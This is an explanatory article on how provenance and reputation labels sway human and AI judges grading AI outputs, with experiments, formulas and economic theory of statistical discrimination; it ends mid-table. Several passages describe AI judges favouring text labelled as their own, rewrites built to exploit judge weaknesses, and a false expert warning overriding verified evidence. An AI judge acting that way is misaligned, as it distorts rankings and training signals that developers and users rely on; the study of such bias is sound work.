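# How Provenance and Reputation Labels Bias the Evaluation of AI Outputs

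## How AI outputs are graded and what a provenance label is

People often score the same text differently when they believe a different author wrote it, and so do the AI systems that now do much of the grading. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Label Effects* with answers to health questions. They labeled each answer "Human Authored" or "AI-Generated", regardless of who wrote it, and asked 40 people without medical training to rate their trust in it from 1 to 5. The same answers appeared under both labels across the group, but no participant saw the same answer twice with different labels. Answers by human professionals averaged 3.67 when labeled as human and 3.56 when labeled as AI.

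A provenance label is any statement, true or false, that an evaluator sees about who or what produced an output. It is also a reputation label if it names a source that the evaluator may already hold in high or low regard, such as a well-known model, a famous university or an expert. The label effect is the change that the label alone causes in the score or verdict for the same content. In a blind evaluation, the evaluator sees no provenance label.

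Developers use grades of AI outputs to compare models before a release, and customers consult rankings built from those grades. Much training also uses grades directly, teaching a model to produce what its graders scored highly. If labels bias the grades, that bias affects all of these uses.

### Scores and choices

An evaluator can score a single output, or compare two outputs for the same task and pick the better one. Scoring needs a criterion and a scale, such as 1 to 7 for how closely a reply follows its instructions. A common variant replaces the scale with a rubric, a list of requirements that the output either meets or misses. Scores are simple to collect, but two graders may use the same scale differently, and a coarse scale hides small differences. Comparing two outputs avoids inconsistent use of a scale, but twenty models make 190 possible pairs for every task, and the choices can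 be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Evaluators usually fit a statistical model to turn choices into a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, each system *i* has a strength *s*ᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put such strengths on a logarithmic scale. The public Arena leaderboard ranks AI models this way, using its visitors' votes. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes applying pass-or-fail rubric checks to business tasks and using pairwise choices to judge depth of analysis and quality of presentation.

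The grading format affects how easily an irrelevant feature can sway a verdict. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two replies an AI judge preferred, rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the judge decide again. Across four judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge chose between the replies and in about 9% when it scored each separately. On another set of replies, designed to match in quality, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges choosing between two replies declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. The percentages do not apply to provenance labels, because the edits changed only the replies' wording. But labels could plausibly sway verdicts in the same way, since a judge that rarely declares ties needs some basis for choosing between replies of similar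 quality.

Rankings from pairwise comparisons can still be accurate overall, because mistakes on single pairs can cancel over many comparisons. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that these rankings agree strongly with rankings by accuracy wherever correct answers exist to check against. Errors caused by a label that always appears on the same model's work are less likely to cancel, because they all push that model's ranking in the same direction.

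### Who does the grading

Crowd raters, experts and AI judges all grade AI outputs, sometimes within one evaluation. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) describes a contest between AI systems that make instructional videos. An AI judge did the first round of grading. Crowd raters then compared the leading systems' videos two at a time, without knowing which system had made which. Finally, a panel of ten teachers, school principals and professors decided the final ranking.

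Expert grading is slow. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts ranked unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time and cost far less.

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs. It receives a prompt containing the task, the output and the grading instructions, and returns a number or a choice, often with a short explanation. By November 2026, AI judges could match a human colleague on some work. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, AI judges agreed with a reference engineer on 85% to 86% of rubric verdicts, and a second engineer agreed with the reference engineer on 85%. All of these figures are probably inflated, because when the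 AI judges were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before confirming or overturning it. When choosing the better of two attempts, Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the reference engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9.

### How labels reach evaluators

The most direct way to give an AI judge a provenance label is to put it in the prompt. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) added a sentence after the two candidate texts, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." The judge reads that sentence in the same input as the texts it has to grade, and nothing in the prompt's structure forces it to keep the label separate from the texts.

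Other routes are less deliberate. People who collect outputs from several models tend to put the model's name in the filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) found that changing the filename is enough to shift AI judges' scores. Document formats store metadata about authors and software, and Popov notes that EU law now requires AI output to carry a machine-readable mark. Papers have author lines, chat windows and product pages display the model's name, and a report on a security flaw usually names the person, company or tool that found it in its header.

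Evaluators can close some of these routes. In some of its pairwise tests, Artificial Analysis randomly renames competing submissions "A" and "B". It also tells its rubric judges not to infer facts from filenames unless the content supports them.

### The label effect and the blind baseline

For scores, the definition is a subtraction:

label effect of A against B = mean score under label A − mean score under label B, for the same content

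The means matter because a grader's scores vary from one reading to the next. So does the condition on content. Sun and colleagues crossed the true source of each answer with the label on it, which gives four average trust ratings from their human participants:

| True source | Human label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 | 0.14 |

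The human label raised trust in both kinds of answer, and participants trusted the AI's answers more under either label. Someone who looked only at honestly labelled answers would compare 3.67 with 3.78 and conclude that readers slightly favour AI. They would miss the label effect, because the AI's answers gained more trust from their text than they lost from their label.

Two labelled conditions still leave an ambiguity. If A scores higher than B, the evaluator may be adding points for A, taking points off for B, or both. Only a blind baseline, the score of the same content with no label, can tell these apart. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, measured one. Ten language models each chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a common list of 200, then graded one another's sets on a scale from 1 to 7. They graded first without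 labels and later with the label "your own selection" or "another language model", which the experimenters attached regardless of the truth. Four of the ten judges show how much the baseline adds:

| Judge | "Your own selection", relative to blind | "Another language model", relative to blind | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.275 | −0.023 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.019 | −0.340 | 0.321 |
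| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.302 | −0.339 | 0.641 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.192 | −0.384 | 0.192 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have nearly the same label effect for opposite reasons. Compared with their blind scores, Claude scored work higher under its own label and about the same under the other label, while GPT-5.5 scored work about the same under its own label and lower under the other. Llama 4 Maverick scored work lower under both labels, but its scores deserve less weight because it used so little of the scale. Without the blind scores, its label effect of 0.192 would have looked like a bonus for its own work.

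Removing a label takes away its meaning, but it also takes away a line of text, and the extra line might itself affect a judge. Sun and colleagues therefore gave their AI judges a placebo, a source line in the same position and format that read only "[TAG]". Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used a different placebo, a badge that looks credible but carries no information, alongside blind, true and reversed labels on the same summaries. They treat the blind condition as the reference and call a judge cue-invariant if

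P(*r* | *X*, *C*) = P(*r* | *X*)

where *X* is the texts, *C* the label and *r* the judge's ranking. In words, once the texts are fixed, changing the label does not change how likely each ranking is.

### Label swaps and the verdict shift rate

When evaluators choose between two outputs, there are no scores to subtract, so researchers use a label swap. The judge sees response 1 with label A and response 2 with label B, and later sees the same responses in the same order with the labels reversed. Researchers need both labellings because the response with the favoured label in a single comparison might have won on merit. Keeping the order fixed cancels out any habit of picking whichever response comes first.

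The verdict shift rate measures how far the choices move. Suppose a judge compares ten invented pairs, with "expert" on one response and "language model" on the other:

| Pairs | Choice with "expert" on response 1 | Choice with "expert" on response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Response 1 | Response 1 |
| 2 | Response 2 | Response 2 |
| 4 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
| 1 | Response 2 | Response 1 |

The judge picked the same response both times in five of the ten pairs, followed the expert label in four, and went against it in one. Its verdict therefore changed in 50% of pairs. The net shift toward the response labelled "expert" was smaller, at 30 percentage points, because the judge chose response 1 seven times under the first labelling and four times under the second.

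Marioriyad and colleagues define the verdict shift rate in words as the share of verdicts that change, but the percentages they report are net shifts. The net figure is arguably more useful because it shows direction, and random flips in each direction tend to cancel out. When the researchers labelled one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, GPT-4o's rate on factual questions was 30, meaning that it picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer carried the newer date.

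Let *d* be the quality gap between the two responses as the judge would see it blind, and let *L* be the effect of label A relative to label B. If labels add to or subtract from perceived quality, the gap is *d* + *L* under one labelling and *d* − *L* when the labels are swapped. The verdict changes only when *L* is larger in size than *d*, so a judge can be sensitive to labels and still show a shift rate of zero if every pair in the test has an obvious winner. Because *L* is only the difference between the two labels' effects, a swap without a blind baseline, like a comparison of two scores, cannot separate a bonus for A from a penalty for B.

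### Style, self-preference and labels

An evaluator may favour a model's work because of how it reads, because the evaluator is that same model, or because of the label on it. Studies often treat these causes as one, though each needs its own test.

A preference for a style is a reaction to the text, so researchers test for it by changing the text. Tripathi and colleagues did so with their assertive and flattering rewrites. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the worse answer in each pair to exploit suspected weaknesses in a judge, such as a preference for novelty. The error rate rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points across seven judges. Neither result is a label effect, because the content changed. A preference for a style is also not always an error. In *GDPval*, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, which a client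 may reasonably care about.

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. It is hard to measure because a judge may also rate its own outputs higher when they are in fact better. In the blind round of the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The average advantage for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points once the analysis adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

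The same experiment isolates the effect of the label unusually well. The selections consisted of ready-made sentences, so they could not reveal a model's prose style, and the labels named no model, so no model's reputation could affect the scores. Selections labelled "your own selection" still scored an average of 0.43 points higher than those labelled "another language model", while the true source made a difference of only 0.02. Self-preference may still occur in ordinary prose, where a judge has far more of its own habits to recognise.

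Label bias and favouritism toward a model family also call for different remedies. Artificial Analysis draws its judges from three developers to limit favouritism toward any one family. This does little about label bias if all three judges respond to a label in the same direction, because averaging their scores doesn't remove a shared error.

Even when labels are removed, an output's style can reveal its source. For *GDPval*, OpenAI removed model names from filenames but left the content unchanged. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. If an expert guessed the source from such signs and scored the work accordingly, the guess acted as a label. Researchers cannot use blind scores as a baseline to remove that effect, because the scores already include it.

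## When a source's reputation is evidence and when it is bias

A label effect is sometimes reasonable, because evaluators cannot observe quality directly. When they read a text, they may miss a subtle error or overrate a fluent paragraph. If a source has usually produced good work, its name is further evidence about the next piece. Experimenters often attach false labels, but responding to them may still be reasonable because the evaluator does not know they are false.

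The economist Edmund Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, illustrated this reasoning with a traveller in a strange town who has to choose between dinner at the hotel and dinner elsewhere. If the traveller thinks the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time, and finding out about individual restaurants is too much trouble, it is rational always to eat elsewhere. The hotel will sometimes be better, but the rule still gives the best results on average.

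### The weighted estimate

Suppose a source's outputs vary in quality around an average *m*, with variance *t*. An evaluator reads one output and arrives at a reading *x*, which is the true quality plus a random error with variance *s*. The evaluator can mix the reading with the source's average, putting a weight *w* on the reading:

estimate = *w*·*x* + (1 − *w*)·*m*

If the error in the reading is independent of the output's true quality, the expected squared error of this estimate is

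*w*²·*s* + (1 − *w*)²·*t*

The first term comes from misreading the text, and the second from treating the output as typical of its source. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *w* = *t*/(*t* + *s*), so the best estimate is

(*t*·*x* + *s*·*m*) / (*t* + *s*)

The formula gives more weight to reputation when the reading is noisy (large *s*) and more to the text when the source is erratic (large *t*). *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) uses the same formula for an employer who combines a job applicant's test score with the average skill of the applicant's group.

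Suppose the reading is 6 and *s* = *t* = 1, so that reading and reputation count equally. If the source's average is 8, the estimate is (6 + 8)/2 = 7.0. If the average is 5, the estimate is 5.5. The label changes the estimate for the same text by 1.5 points, yet each estimate is the best guess for someone who sees one output and knows the source's true average. Using the label halves the expected squared error, from 1 to 0.5.

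### Why the same estimate fails for comparing sources

Now suppose the evaluator wants to know which source is better. Both produce work that averages 6, but their reputations are still 8 and 5. Over many outputs, the random errors in the readings cancel, and the average reading approaches 6 for both sources. But every estimate for a given source includes the same *m*, so the average scores approach 7.0 and 5.5, and the gap is still 1.5 points after ten thousand outputs.

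More generally, if *Q* is a source's true average, its average score approaches (*t*·*Q* + *s*·*m*)/(*t* + *s*). This equals *Q* only if *m* already equaled *Q*, in which case the comparison was unnecessary.

An evaluator comparing sources can still use reputation, but should apply it once per source, after averaging the blind readings, rather than once per output. Suppose the evaluator treats each reputation as a guess at the source's true average, with variance 1. The average of *n* readings varies around that true average with variance (*s* + *t*)/*n*, which is 0.02 for 100 outputs. Reputation then gets a weight of 0.02/1.02, or about 2%, and the gap shrinks to 0.06 points.

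A somewhat wrong reputation can improve guesses about single outputs while distorting the ranking. In the example, a reputation that is off by *b* points adds *b*²/4 to the squared error. The source with the reputation of 5 is off by 1, so the error with its label is 0.75, still better than the blind error of 1. The source with the reputation of 8 is off by 2, so the error with its label is 1.5, and the evaluator would do better to ignore it. A customer deciding whether to rely on one answer could reasonably use the first label, but neither label should affect a leaderboard.

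### Statistical discrimination

Economists call this kind of inference statistical discrimination. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) defines it for individuals as a case where two people show an employer the same signal, but the employer infers different productivity because their identities differ. Phelps contrasted it with Gary Becker's earlier theory, in which employers dislike hiring certain groups. An employer without that dislike may still mark down black applicants or women if the employer believes that they perform worse on average and that learning more about each applicant costs too much. Phelps wrote that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical."

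Aigner and Cain separated unfairness to individuals from unfairness to groups. If employers have the averages right, an excellent applicant from a weaker group loses out, but each group's average pay matches its average productivity. They also doubted that mistaken beliefs about averages could last, because an employer who overpays one group should lose business to employers who judge better. That argument holds only if employers eventually learn how well people work. An AI judge that scores essays may never get such feedback, in which case nothing corrects its false beliefs about a source.

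Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed empirical work on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% of papers considered inaccurate beliefs. They warn that researchers can mistake such beliefs for dislike or for accurate inference. Label experiments have the same problem, because a 1.5-point effect could come from an accurate belief about a source, a false belief, or a liking for its name unrelated to quality.

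### The halo effect

The weighted estimate assumes that the label doesn't change how the evaluator reads the text. This assumption fails under the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone influences judgments of their separate qualities. The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* reproduces early figures from the psychologist Edward Thorndike. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique and 0.64 with those for character. These correlations cannot prove a halo effect, because good qualities may really occur together.

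Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two interviews with the same Belgian instructor, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, and most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Another 34 students watched without sound and rated his appearance about the same in both, so his looks had not changed. Most of the students the researchers asked denied that liking or disliking him had affected their ratings.

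Nisbett and Wilson distinguish guessing at qualities one cannot see from misjudging qualities one can see. Guessing can be a reasonable use of reputation, much like the weighted estimate. Misjudging changes the evaluator's reading of the output, so the evaluator may then count the reputation twice. Suppose the unbiased reading is 6 and the reputation is 8, so the score should be their average, 7. If the reputation first lifts the reading to 7, the average becomes 7.5. The students' denials suggest that asking evaluators whether this happened is a poor way to detect it.

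### How scores and reputations feed each other

Reputations come partly from earlier scores, so an advantage in one evaluation can carry into the next. The sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in science and named it the Matthew effect, after the Gospel line that those who have will be given more. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) draws on interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly observed that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. One physicist recalled his irritation, before he was known, when a famous colleague got the credit for something he had also worked out, and added that he was now probably getting credit for other people's ideas. The laureates' testimony is more believable because they benefited from the effect, but it does not measure the effect's size.

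Recognition also brings better facilities, which help a scientist earn more recognition, and it brings readers. Merton cites a finding that any one chemist read only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals, and suggests that a famous name makes a paper more visible. He thought this could help science as a whole by directing attention, even though it was unfair to individuals.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, each round's average scores become the next round's reputations. Two sources that both deserve a 6 start with reputations of 8 and 5, then score 7.0 and 5.5, then 6.5 and 5.75. As long as every round adds fresh, independent readings, the gap halves each time, so the loop delays the correction but does not prevent it. The gap lasts much longer if a halo effect pulls the readings toward the reputation. It can last indefinitely if evaluators stop reading the lower-rated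 source, or if the favoured source uses its rewards to produce better work.

Earlier scores can influence the new scores that AI judges give. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores with this information than without it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude and by 14 with GPT-4.1. The revision label and attempt number may also have contributed to these drops.

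Results from selected models and tasks suggest that this was not careful weighing of evidence. Adding the block of information changed the scores markedly, but changing the prior score within the tested range made comparatively little further difference, even though a prior score of 1 should shift the weighted estimate much more than a prior score of 3.

### Tests that separate information from bias

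The most direct test is whether labels make evaluations more accurate. Researchers can take outputs of known quality, such as answers to questions with settled solutions, and compare an evaluator's errors with and without the label. The labels have to be true, or false as often as they are in practice. Swapping labels would not work, because it deliberately breaks the link between name and quality. For the same reason, Kapetanovic and colleagues' test on industry data measures only the harm from bad information. When they showed judges a wrong earlier classification, it prevented 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgments to the wrong answer shown.

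Researchers can also check whether the label effect shrinks as the evidence gets clearer. In the weighted estimate, the label effect between sources with averages *m*₁ and *m*₂ is

*s*·(*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*t* + *s*)

For two sources with average scores of 8 and 5, reducing the error variance from 1 to 0.1 cuts the effect of reputation from 1.5 points to 0.27. The effect disappears when the reading is exact.

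Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on invented scenarios in which two sources contradict each other. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers swapped these records, kept everything else the same, and measured how far the models' choices moved. In a separate condition, a trusted record settled the question. Five of the models show how widely the results varied:

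| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when records were swapped | Accuracy once a trusted record settled the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 100% |

GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record when it had little other evidence, and it still answered correctly when it had proof. This is a sensible use of reputation. Zhang and colleagues did not set a right answer for the disputed cases, but the other evidence was matched, so the better record was a good reason to prefer one source. Qwen3.8-27B therefore failed to use evidence when it did not shift at all, although the same result would look like impartiality in a label experiment. This behavior can change, as it did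 in the related Qwen3.5-27B, where restating the facts about each source raised the shift from 1 point to 26, and organizing them by source with a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.

A supposed expert's opinion can sway an AI judge even when the judge has clear evidence against it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a case in which two AI judges could inspect a database after an agent had moved it to a new system. One judge also saw a false warning, presented as an expert's. Both judges confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the one with the warning deferred to the "expert" and failed the work, scoring it 0.70, against 0.99 without the warning. Because the judge had already checked the facts, an expert's opinion should have counted for almost nothing.

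Invented names can also help test whether a label's effect comes from reputation, because they have no track record. If an invented name moves scores as much as a famous one, the famous name's reputation cannot explain the effect. In a code-review experiment, *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* found that invented names and the label "an external assistant" also changed decisions. Such labels can still carry information, since the judge can infer from "assistant" that a machine probably wrote the code. A placebo like Sun and colleagues' "[TAG]" avoids that problem.

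### When a good record stops being a guide

A source's track record is evidence about the kind of work that produced it. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether AI agents have fixed real software problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing code changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the finding does not show a fixed limit on their ability. But someone who judged an agent's next code change by its benchmark score would expect too much of that change.

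A record also becomes less informative when the model changes but keeps its name. The old average may still be the best starting guess, but the new model's work could lie much further from it, so the evaluator should use a larger *t*. With a reading of 6 and a reputation of 8, raising *t* from 1 to 4 lowers the estimate from 7.0 to 6.4. An evaluator who keeps the old weights will be slow to notice either an improvement or a decline.

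An unverified label is even weaker evidence, because the named source may not have produced the work. Suppose that such a label is genuine half the time, and that otherwise the work comes from a source that averages 5. A reading of 6 is then evidence against the label, since it is closer to 5 than to the named source's average of 8. If quality and reading errors both follow normal distributions, the chance that the label is genuine falls from 50% to 32%, and the best estimate falls from 7.0 to about 6.0, so the label adds almost nothing to the reading. Labels are also easy to fake, and people have more reason to fake a name the more it raises scores.

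## AI judges told which model wrote the work

A label that names an AI model can affect an AI judge because the named model may have a good or bad reputation, or because the name may be the judge's own. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects with ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a post of about 200 words for each of ten blog titles. All three then judged the 30 posts without labels, with true labels, and with two different sets of false labels. Across the three labeled conditions, each model's posts appeared once under every name.

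In one task, the judges picked the best post for each title. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all chose their own posts less often when those posts were labelled as Gemini's than when they had no label. Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without labels, 60% under its own name, 54% under ChatGPT's and 18% under Gemini's. Gemini chose its own 45% of the time without labels, 11% under its own name and 51% under Claude's. ChatGPT chose its own 50% of the time without labels, 45% under its own name and 26% under Gemini's. The largest swings in the study reached 50 percentage points.

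The judges also rated each post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. These ratings shifted in the same directions as the votes, but by at most 12% of the scale. Informativeness ratings changed most, and conciseness ratings hardly changed.

Saraf and colleagues conclude that the "Claude" label raises scores and the "Gemini" label lowers them, whichever model wrote the post. They also write that judges favoured posts they believed to be their own, but the cited votes do not show this, because Gemini and Claude were voting for their own posts labelled with a rival's name.

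The voting figures probably exaggerate the effect of any single label, because all three labels changed at once. When Claude's posts carried Gemini's name, ChatGPT's posts carried Claude's, so the drop to 18% combines a penalty for one name with a bonus for another. The sample was also small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

### Changing only the filename

Popov tested newer judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) with far more repetitions. Popov preregistered both studies, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

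The first study used four texts that Popov had written without AI help and never put online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an exam answer and a book extract. The judges had to rate the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, to one decimal place, and return only the number. The filename was either "Document" or "Document_from_" followed by Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored each text under each filename 152 times, for 10,944 calls in all.

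The filename typically moved the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points. That is 1% to 2% of the scale, but the judges only gave scores between 2.5 and 6.8. The largest gap between two filenames on the same text was 0.85 points, from Sonnet on the book extract. This was 44% of the gap between Sonnet's average scores for the best and worst of the four texts.

The judges did not agree on whether a model's name was good or bad. Compared with the plain filename, a rival's name raised Sonnet's scores by 0.28 points on average, lowered Argon's by 0.18 and lowered Sol's by 0.02. Nor did they consistently favour their own brand. The table shows how much higher each judge scored a text under its own brand's name than under the two rival names:

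| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Book extract | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Chess overview | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Only Argon favoured its own brand on all four texts, and its bonus was tiny. Sonnet's average was −0.10, but it scored two texts half a point lower and another three quarters of a point higher when they carried its own name.

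A judge might still favour its own name on work it could plausibly have written. For the second study, Popov had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write ten academic pieces, ten general essays and ten reports. The same three judges each scored all 90 texts 12 times under each of eight filenames, for a total of 25,920 calls. The filenames now also included another human name, Catherine, and a neutral version number, "_v2".

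This design separates a preference for a model family's writing from a preference for its name:

| Judge | Bonus for its own family's texts, without a name | Bonus for its own name over rival names, on those texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The first column adjusts for each judge's strictness and each family's writing quality. Sonnet's result in the second column is too small to distinguish from zero. For Sol and Argon, the writing influenced self-preference much more than the name did, so hiding the filename would leave most of it in place.

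### Persistent and document-specific effects

Sonnet's contradictory reactions to its own name led Popov to split the label effect into two parts. For label *l* on document *d*:

label effect = *a*(*l*) + *b*(*l*, *d*)

The first term, *a*, is the persistent label effect, which is the same for every document. The second, *b*, is the document-specific effect, which averages to zero across documents. For example, on average Argon scored texts 0.05 points lower under the name Chen than under the name Sergey. But it scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen and the book extract 0.35 points lower.

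The persistent share is the variance of *a* divided by the combined variance of *a* and *b*. The table gives the standard deviation of each part for the four human-written texts, followed by the persistent share in both studies:

| Judge | Persistent part | Document-specific part | Persistent share, human-written texts | Persistent share, AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.07 | 0.06 | 57% | 64% |
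| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 19% | 18% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.11 | 0.09 | 62% | 63% |

Four texts are too few for a reliable split. The 95% interval for Sonnet's share is 10% to 88% on those texts, compared with 13% to 26% on the 90 AI-written texts. Popov writes that the document-specific effect is at least as big as the persistent one, but the shares support this only for Sonnet.

Averaging scores over many documents removes nearly all of the document-specific effect but leaves the persistent one. With Sonnet's figures, the typical distortion of a single document's score is √(0.11² + 0.22²), or about 0.25 points. Averaged over 100 documents with the same label, it is √(0.11² + 0.22²/100), or about 0.11. A leaderboard with many tasks is therefore distorted mainly by the persistent effect, while an author who submits one manuscript is subject to both. Grading that manuscript 100 times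 would not reduce either effect, because both stay the same on every repetition.

Some of the document-specific effect may have little to do with authorship, since almost any change to a prompt can affect a model's scores. The "_v2" filename could serve as a placebo, but the preregistered tests do not compare it with the brand names.

The effect of a label also seems to depend on how the file reaches the judge. Popov sent the main requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models but strips the names from uploaded files, so Popov put the filename and text together in the prompt. Sonnet then gave the exam answer 3.56 without a name and 4.25 with Claude's name, a bonus of 0.69. In a small follow-up inside Anthropic's own software, the bonus disappeared when the same text was pasted into the prompt, with scores of 5.57 without the name and 5.58 with it. When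 Sonnet opened the text as an uploaded file, it gave 4.77 without the name and 4.49 with it, a penalty of 0.28. The follow-up covered only one judge and one text, but it suggests that a label effect measured in one setup may not apply to another.

### Labels that name no model

A model's brand name conveys both its reputation and whether the work is the judge's own, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem in their story experiment, where ten judges scored sets of ready-made ingredients, by using the labels "your own selection" and "another language model".

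In the blind round, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. To allow for differences in quality and leniency, the researchers fitted a model that splits each score into parts:

score = baseline + judge's leniency + quality of the selecting model's choices + quality of the particular selection + self-preference + noise

Across all ten judges, the self-preference term was 0.18 points. It was close to zero only with Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 excluded, both of which barely distinguished between selections.

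The average can be near zero even if some judges favour their own work and others mark it down. When the researchers kept all ten judges and allowed for differences in self-preference between them, the average was again 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.44. The blind round therefore gave no clear evidence of a shared self-preference, but it did not rule out a moderate one.

For the labelled round, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally when blind, one by the judge and one by another model. Each judge had 40 such pairs. It scored both selections in every pair under both labels, three times each, which gives a two-by-two design with 4,800 scores. The averages were:

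| True source | Labelled "your own selection" | Labelled "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.42 or 0.43 points, whichever model had made the selection. If the experiment had used only true labels, the gap would have been similar (4.92 against 4.48), but there would have been no way to tell whether the label or the work caused it.

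All ten judges gave higher scores under the self-label than under the other label, by between 0.19 points (Llama 4 Maverick) and 0.65 (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B). Compared with the blind baseline, six judges raised their scores under the self-label and lowered them under the other label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the four exceptions, behaved like Claude Opus 4.7. It clearly raised its scores under the self-label but did not clearly lower them under the other label.

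The split between bonus and penalty is less certain than the total. The labelled prompt also described the ingredients as chosen earlier as "most useful" for a story, while the blind prompt described them only as coming from a larger pool. That praise could have raised scores under either label.

Chae and colleagues then repeated the test on 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The label therefore did more than make the judges generous, possibly because they associated their own work with bold ideas, which are harder to carry out.

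### Telling a judge that it is a different model

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) changed the name of the judge, whereas the experiments described so far changed the name on the work. The idea came from a failed replication. In a word-association task, the researchers gave models a list of good and bad words, such as "peace" and "agony", and asked them to put one of two model names after each. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of their choices. But when the researchers used GPT-4o through its programming interface, the preference disappeared, and only 51% to 53% of its choices favoured GPT.

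The difference seems to come from the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. These instructions apparently include the model's name on the website, but a model used through the programming interface may not be told its name. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0.

The researchers could therefore assign an identity with one line in the system prompt. The percentages below are the share of choices that favoured the model's true name over the rival's:

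| Model and rival | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
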